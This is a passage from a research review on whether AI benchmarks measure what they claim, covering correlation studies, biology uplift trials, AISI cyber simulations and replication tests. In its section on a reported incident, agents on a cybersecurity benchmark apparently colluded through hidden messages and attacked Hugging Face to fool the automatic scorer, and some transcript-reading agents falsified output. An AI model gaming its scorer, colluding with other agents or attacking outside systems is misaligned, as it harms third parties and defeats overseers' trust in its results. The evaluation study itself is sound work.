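Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, testing 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks concern capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Psychologists usually check a new test against one they have already validated, but few AI benchmarks have been validated. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure and compared correlations within and between groups.

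The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored little better than the median one. On the other four, the models' rankings seemed to depend on whether they answered in the expected format. In one of these, the instructions called for one-word answers, but the correct answers to 52 of the 1,000 questions were two words long, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Correlations within a group averaged 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. They were often near or below zero between two refusal benchmarks, two bias benchmarks or two benchmarks for detecting unsafe content. Desai and colleagues do not conclude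 that these benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

The capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlated with each other, but reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other groups, the average correlation within capability groups was no higher than the average between them. These results give little support to the idea that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things.

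The method can detect a real distinction. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks (average correlation −0.42), as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

### Comparing answers to individual questions

Rankings don't show which questions each model got right. For 37 benchmarks with right and wrong answers, Desai and colleagues also used a model from *item response theory*, the branch of educational testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together:

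P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent, and when θ is one unit higher than b, the chance is about 73 percent.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted a held-out fifth of the answers. They scored each version by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely improve this score, the two benchmarks may measure the same thing.

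| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The results mostly match the rankings. Allowing for separate abilities helped less with a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than with two reasoning benchmarks. This is hard to explain if reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities that the benchmarks measure well.

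This analysis assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that researchers need to check this assumption carefully, and calls for developers to publish models' answers to individual questions so that others can check it. Desai and colleagues accept that the assumption probably fails for some of their benchmarks.

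### Format and mislabelled benchmarks

Desai and colleagues then asked Campbell and Fiske's question of how much measures correlate because they share a method. They tried to predict how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and longer answers that a language model grades. Format was about twice as strong a predictor as concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138.

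With format reduced to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058. This second result is less convincing than it looks because format and concept almost coincide. According to the paper's list of scoring rules, all the benchmarks in this comparison that a language model grades are refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark has another format. The reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may correlate because better models do well on both, not because of how the benchmarks are scored.

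Several of the bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If they measure gender bias, their gender scores should correlate with each other. But scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. An evaluator checking whether two replication benchmarks agree should therefore choose two with different software, tasks and scoring.

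Two bias benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. One question in BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The average absolute correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The label matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues list for the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

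The other is DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Models score worse if their predictions differ more between groups. The benchmark's average correlation, again ignoring sign, was 0.14 higher with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The correlation with knowledge was negative, perhaps because models that know more about real income inequality make predictions that differ more between groups.

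Most of the main findings do not depend on old models. Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024 and repeated the analysis on each half. Eight of nine results held in both halves, and the ninth was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear.

### How general ability creates agreement

Better models do better on most tests, so two benchmarks can agree without having anything specific in common. A *partial correlation* estimates how far they would still agree among models of equal general ability. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.90 with each other, and each correlates at 0.95 with a measure of general ability, G. The partial correlation is

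(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

= (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²)

= −0.0025 / 0.0975 ≈ −0.03

General ability accounts for all of the 0.90 correlation between A and B, so the correlation is weak convergent evidence. After controlling for general ability, a model's score on A does almost nothing to predict its score on B.

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for what all the benchmarks share, though they suggest doing so in future work. With that adjustment, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might turn out to be distinguishable after all.

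When correlations are this high, a small change in one of them can change the partial correlation substantially. If A and B had correlated at 0.92 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would have been 0.18 instead of −0.03. With 53 independent models, the 95 percent interval around −0.03 would run from about −0.30 to 0.25.

Controlling for general capability can also remove part of what the benchmarks are meant to measure. A model might be able to replicate precisely because it is good at planning and fixing its own mistakes, which help with almost any task. A partial correlation near zero would then mean that the two benchmarks do not provide evidence of a special replication skill, but models that pass them might still be able to replicate.

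A strong correlation across a wide range of models can also be much weaker among the few that matter most for safety decisions. The open models in Desai and colleagues' sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Suppose two benchmark scores each combine general ability with an unrelated error, and the standard deviation of ability is three times that of the error. The scores then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. Among the latest models, ability might vary only as much as the error, in which case the correlation would be 0.50.

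Even a perfect rank correlation does not settle the proxy claim, which also depends on a pass mark. If two benchmarks ranked 53 models in the same order, but the top 20 passed one and only the top 5 passed the other, the benchmarks would give conflicting results on whether 15 of the models have the capability.

### Attempts to separate out general ability

In *Safetywashing*, the best-known study of this problem, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. To measure general ability, they combined models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into the weighted sum that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8 percent of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

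MT-Bench, a conversation test that Ren and colleagues treated as an alignment benchmark, correlated with general ability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, correlated at 0.62. Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675. That comparison makes the figures look too high, because a benchmark usually correlates better with a summary of many tests than with any single one. If the summary of general ability captures 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at roughly 0.84 (√0.708). Both alignment benchmarks therefore track general ability somewhat less closely than a typical capability benchmark does.

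Later work has partly confirmed their concern. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, though by only 0.04 on average. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that the relationship between capability scores and robust safety is still poorly characterised, partly because organisations test so differently.

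A dangerous-capability benchmark can correlate highly with general ability without this being a fault in itself. Evaluators expect more capable models to be better at replicating themselves, for example. But if a mathematics test ranks models the same way as a replication benchmark, evaluators need some other reason to prefer the replication benchmark.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, proposes a more elaborate statistical model. Psychologists often explain test scores with a *latent factor model*,

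x = Lf + e,

where x is a list of one subject's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L states how much each test draws on each ability, and e is error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded test. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model adds two assumptions from research on AI. A language model's hidden abilities depend partly on its number of parameters, and its scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

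Kearns fitted several versions of a factor model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. In the ordinary linear version, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size.

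The thesis's own results suggest instead that the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 percent. Size also explains only part of the agreement between tasks. When Kearns adjusted the scores for number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size still differ in general ability, presumably because they were trained differently.

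Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the highest scores on a task left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task.

The approach is still sensible because it requires the evaluator to state what general ability is and how it affects scores, but it does not yet help much with dangerous capabilities. Kearns used no safety benchmarks, and developers of closed models often do not publish parameter counts. The approach also needs many models with results on the same tests, whereas the studies of replication described earlier had only one model in common.

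### WMDP, the one dangerous-capability benchmark

Desai and colleagues' collection includes only one dangerous-capability benchmark, WMDP. They excluded tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, which rules out any realistic test of replication.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. What a model knows is a narrower question than whether it could help someone make a weapon. Developers have continued to use the test, and Desai and colleagues list it among the benchmarks for xAI's Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

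Their results provide little evidence about whether WMDP measures hazardous knowledge. They grouped it under "unsafe behaviour" with a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. When they paired the tests in this group with capability benchmarks, giving models separate abilities improved predictions by an average of 0.016, not much more than the 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks. Answers to these tests may therefore mostly reflect general ability, but the group average does not show whether that is true of WMDP itself.

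Refusals distort the WMDP scores further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. Its highest possible score was therefore 33.4 percent, while random guessing would average 25 percent. A model that knows a great deal but refuses often can thus score about the same as one that knows little. Evaluators who want to study how hazardous knowledge correlates with other benchmark scores should test versions of the models that do not refuse.

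Experiments provide better evidence than correlations here. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, described earlier, show that WMDP's biology scores depend partly on knowledge of biology, and their test with the questions hidden suggests that the scores also depend on skill at multiple-choice tests. A correlation with another multiple-choice biology test would not separate these two influences, because both could affect scores on that test too.

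### When the parts need not correlate

Weak correlations do not always count against a benchmark. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five indicators, including heart rate and breathing. These need not correlate with one another, because each matters to the baby's condition in its own right rather than as a measure of the same hidden quality.

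A dangerous capability may require several abilities that are unrelated to each other. Replication, for example, might require both earning money and installing software, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose half of all models can earn enough money, half can install a working copy, and the two abilities are unrelated. Tests of the two abilities would have zero correlation. Yet if both tests were accurate, the quarter of models that passed both would be exactly the ones that had both abilities. An evaluator who dropped one test because it did not correlate with the other would make the benchmark worse.

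This is a good reply when the tests cover different parts of a capability, but it does not excuse every disagreement. Two tests of installing software should still rank models similarly, and so should two benchmarks that are each presented as covering all of replication. The evaluator also has to say what the parts are before looking at the correlations. Otherwise, whenever two benchmarks disagreed, their makers could say the benchmarks measured different parts.

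Evaluators who argue that the parts of a capability need not correlate can't then cite a strong correlation between them as evidence that the benchmark is valid. The correlation might only show that better models do better on each part. The case for the benchmark then depends on whether the evaluators chose the right parts and combined them correctly, which correlations between the parts can't show.

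## Evidence from outside the benchmark: trials, realistic simulations and incidents

*Criterion evidence* compares a benchmark's scores with something outside the benchmark that people already accept as a sign of the capability, whereas a correlation between two benchmarks compares one set of artificial tasks with another. For a dangerous capability, evaluators want to know whether the score predicts what happens when someone, or the model itself, tries to use the capability.

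To find out whether a benchmark predicts what models can do in practice, researchers need scores and outcomes for several systems, including some with low scores. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a biology test and then helps novices grow a virus. The test may have predicted this, but a model that scored 20 percent might have helped them just as much. Universities have the same problem with entrance exams, because they see later grades only for the applicants they admitted.

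Evaluators cannot safely release a model onto the internet to check whether its replication score was right, so they rely on partial criteria, such as experiments with people, simulations that resemble the real activity, and records of incidents.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

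The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

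Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all five of the study's tasks, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantities of RNA. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

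### Comparing the trial with written scores

Models of that period did very well on written biology tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of open-ended biology questions on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38 percent. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than that, which implies a score of about 61 percent. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts' 44 percent.

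Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues also used in the study of novices described earlier. The trial is therefore a fairly direct check on whether a high written score means that a model can give a beginner practical help, and it provides little support for that inference. It can't show whether the scores predict practical help, because every participant with AI help had strong models. Testing that would have required a third group with models that score badly on the same tests.

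AISI also found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result may conflict less than it seems to with the much smaller effects in the laboratory trial, because odds ratios overstate the increase in the success rate when success is common. If 40 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, then 76 percent of the AI group did, a 1.9-fold increase that fits within Hong and colleagues' interval. If only 5 percent of the internet group did, the increase would be about fourfold, well outside that interval.

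AISI uses a language model to grade each written plan on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the plan lacks an essential component. To validate the scores, AISI had some of the plans tried in a laboratory. These trials support the scoring rule, since a plan with a high score can work, but they don't establish whether a beginner could carry it out.

### What the interval leaves open

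The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with AI help making beginners anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed at a task to more than two and a half times as likely. For the main three-task sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32 and an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 beginners would finish the sequence with the internet alone, that interval implies that between 46 and 155 would finish it with AI help, a difference that would matter to someone deciding whether to release an AI model.

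The trial was too small to settle this because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In those forecasts, AI help slightly more than doubled the success rate, and the trial doesn't rule that out. It does contradict the forecast that 27 percent of participants with AI help would succeed, since only 5.2 percent did. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor basis for concluding that the models are harmless or that written tests exaggerate the benefit by some known amount.

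### Why a high score might not help a beginner

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, differ from the questions beginners ask. An expert can usually tell when an answer is wrong, but the participants often couldn't. In the DNA task, the models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but asked for the right ones about as often.

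Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Another possibility is that the participants didn't use the models well. They had only four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But the people who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In AISI's internal studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither finding shows how heavier use would affect success, since people who are already making progress may have more to ask about.

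The trial also made some things easier than in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were available only in the last weeks of the trial, and both are now well over a year old.

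### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Computer attacks are easier to simulate than laboratory work because real attacks also take place on computers. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model must complete 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI groups these steps into nine milestones for scoring.

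AISI can use the simulation to check its shorter tests, which each cover a separate skill such as finding a flaw in a website. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded at 73 percent of separate expert-level tasks and was the first model to complete the whole simulation. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

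| Model | Full attacks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the table can't show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is more reliable than the earlier one. The average number of steps, 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is a little more informative.

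The models that do best on separate tasks also get furthest in the simulation, but their scores on those tasks can't be used to calculate how often they complete it. If each of the 32 steps had been an independent expert task with a 73 percent success rate, Mythos Preview would have completed the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. It actually completed it three times in ten. Many of the steps are presumably easier than expert tasks, and the model can try again when something fails.

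Scores on separate tasks can also overstate how reliably a model will complete a simulation. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest separate tasks on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process, but it completed the simulation in only three of ten attempts.

Models with similar scores on separate tasks can also perform differently in a multi-step simulation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks. In the simulation, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell behind even the weaker Sonnet 4.5 in the simulation. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence than the separate-task results because it has only a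 few simulations.

When a model gets stuck, the score doesn't show why. The model may lack the hacking skill for that step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. In April, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", another AISI simulation, which involves attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

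### From a simulation to a defended network

A simulation can serve as a criterion for shorter tests, but it is still only a proxy for a real attack. "The Last Ones" had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

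AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

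AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is true of what the models can do inside the simulation, where better software or a larger budget might improve their results, but not of their success against real companies. The simulated network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one set of security features that did not work well with the simulation software. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected machines directly, although they were supposed to break into the outer ones first.

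Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the design, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so some of its differences from reality may make the attack harder.

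Another evaluator, Irregular, was more cautious about one of the same models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Part of the disagreement may be about what "hardened" means. Irregular also scored the two generations almost equally on evasion, 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas "Zero Energy" separated them completely. If evasion decides whether an attack on a defended company succeeds, a simulation without human defenders could greatly overstate the difference between the models.

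Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using real systems with the owner's permission. For two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for weaknesses. They found several real problems, including a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that the models' skills are useful outside a simulation. But the staff directed the models, and finding a weakness is only part of an attack, so the exercise doesn't show what a model could do alone.

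### Replication scores and real-world replication

AISI's December 2025 report included results from RepliBench, a benchmark of tasks related to self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the same 11. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

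These two statements are compatible. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there, but the average doesn't show this difference. The tasks were also easier than their real counterparts, and a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

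AISI's judgement about the real world is sensible, but it is not criterion evidence, because AISI inferred it from the pattern of scores and the known simplifications rather than from a trial outside the benchmark. The laboratory replication studies described earlier gave the models weak targets or ready access, so they don't provide criterion evidence either. Nobody has yet shown how much a RepliBench score of 60 percent, or of 95 percent, raises the chance of replication in the real world.

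Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. The same report described a nine-stage simulated cyberattack in which models seldom got through the second or third stage. About four months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Models may not improve as quickly on RepliBench, but the report's judgement of "unlikely" was about the models of 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

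Only incidents provide evidence from real systems whose owners have not agreed to a test. The best documented is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, cited in section 1 as an example of a misleading score. Two METR researchers, including Hjalmar Wijk, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

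OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks impossible to solve in the permitted way, a fault that the benchmark's makers estimate affects 30 to 40 percent of its targets. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

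The attack matters for validation because it succeeded against a real company that was not expecting it, rather than an artificial target. An evaluator can therefore treat the group of agents as a known positive case, and a cyber benchmark that found the group incapable of breaking into a real company's systems would be wrong. ExploitGym itself could not record this ability, because an agent given an impossible task could only fail or cheat.

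### What the incident shows about each model

The incident shows what the agents could do under unusual conditions. Filters that might have blocked the attack were switched off for the test. The agents also reached some goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The incident therefore does not show that a single agent could have carried out the attack.

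About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at "Zero Energy". These results are compatible because the targets were different and Sol had a lot of help in July. But an evaluator who tests one agent at a time could underestimate what many copies can do together, and none of AISI's results above concern a group of that size.

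To use the incident as a criterion, an evaluator would also want to run the internal model on other benchmarks and see whether its scores would have given warning. METR could not run the model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and restricted access even for its own researchers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't test the clearest positive case available.

Records of incidents can be unreliable too. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified some of the recorded output, though METR found only small and obvious examples.

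Other incidents involve people as well as models. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such cases show what attackers achieved with a model's help, but an evaluator can't tell how much the model contributed without knowing what the attackers could have done alone.

### Why incidents do not give a success rate

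METR's figures show how many agents took part in the attack, not how often agents that tried it would succeed. About 58 percent of the agents that exchanged messages joined, which is about 2 percent of all the agents if OpenAI launched 30,000. Most of the others never tried. The 700 that did were working together, so their success is closer to one result than to 700.

The number of incidents that people hear about depends on several things at once:

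incidents reported = runs × chance of trying × chance of success × chance of discovery and disclosure

Suppose two models each run a million times and every successful attack becomes public. The first tries to break into an outside system in ten of those runs and succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts. The second tries only once but always succeeds when it tries. We would expect one incident from each, even though their success rates differ tenfold.

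By the same calculation, the absence of incidents can't show that a model lacks an ability. A model that tries once in a million runs has about a 90 percent chance of never trying in 100,000 runs, even if it would succeed every time. AISI's December 2025 report found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. That is reassuring about what models were inclined to do, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had tried, or if someone had told them to.

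Criminals have strong reasons to try using a freely available model to attack companies. If many skilled people had done so for a year and none had succeeded, it would be reasonable to think that the model was not much help. But this inference depends on knowing that they tried, and the incident record may not show that, because failed attacks often go unnoticed and successful ones may stay secret.

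METR has proposed that incident investigators establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could make incidents more useful by also counting comparable attempts that failed, which evaluators need to calculate a success rate. A company could get that count from its own test logs, where it can see every run, but the count would describe the models under test conditions, not when other people use them.

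## Evidence from structured reviews of benchmarks

Trials and realistic simulations are slow and expensive. It is cheaper to assess a benchmark by reading the paper that introduced it and answering a fixed list of questions about validity. These include whether the paper defines the capability, whether the tasks leave out an important part of it, and whether a model could have passed without having it. In a *structured review*, several people apply the same list to many papers.

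A structured review adds a judgement about what benchmark scores mean, which a table of results doesn't contain, but it provides no new information about any model. Because reviewers ask the same questions about every paper, readers can also see exactly where they disagree with a reviewer.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review discussed here. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed articles that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. In a check on 50 articles, the automatic step wrongly removed one of the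 nine that belonged in the review.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8 percent measured something whose definition is contested. If the papers that gave no definition are included, about 59 percent lacked an agreed one. The raw counts in the review's appendix give a slightly lower figure, 55 percent. The review also found that 46.6 percent of the papers reported no evidence of validity.

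The reviewers were fairly generous about what counted as evidence. A paper could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Far fewer papers, only 23 (about 5 percent), compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, although the reviewers judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic in themselves.

A replication benchmark's definition would be contested however carefully its makers wrote it, because other people define replication differently. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which definition they chose and what it excludes. The reviewers also found that 435 papers made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions, and only 18 did not. Even so, a reader who sees only a benchmark's name may have a different definition in mind.

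The review shows how often authors argued that their benchmarks were valid, but a benchmark can be good even if its authors never made that argument. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they cite these results and conclude that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading".

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look. Two reviewers independently read each paper in a random sample of 46. They agreed on whether a paper defined what it measured only 54 percent of the time, when random answers to this yes-or-no question would have agreed 50 percent of the time. They also agreed 54 percent of the time on whether a paper assessed its benchmark's validity and 49 percent of the time on whether the definition was contested, though these questions had more than two possible answers, so random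 answers would have agreed less often. They agreed more often on concrete questions, such as whether the paper included a human baseline (80 percent). The 32.4 percent figure for human baselines is therefore more trustworthy than the figures for definitions and validation.

The review covers few of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as everything published after 2024, including RepliBench.

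The results of a review also depend on its list of questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, which defined "evaluation" differently, some as a narrow procedure for measuring performance and others as an assessment of risks to society. The collection does not cover tests of AI agents, for which researchers have only recently begun to develop good practices. Tests of autonomous replication are tests of agents, so a reviewer would have to adapt a list written for other kinds of evaluation.

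### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, think reviewers should judge the claims based on benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score that is good evidence for a modest claim may not be good evidence for a more ambitious one.

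On their approach, a reviewer first writes down the claim, then asks whether it is about something directly measurable or about an abstract attribute such as reasoning. The further the claim is from what the benchmark measured, the more evidence it needs. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score could support three claims:

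- **The model can answer questions like these.** The benchmark measures this almost directly. The reviewer mainly has to check that the questions cover the three subjects well and that the result holds for other multiple-choice questions.
- **The model can answer graduate-level science questions in general.** The reviewer also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on other tests, such as real exams for doctoral students.
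- **The model can reason.** The reviewer needs evidence of all five kinds of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues consider. Four of these are content, construct, external and *criterion* validity (agreement with a trusted indicator). The fifth, *consequential* validity, concerns the effects of using the test, such as whether it encourages developers to train models for the test itself.

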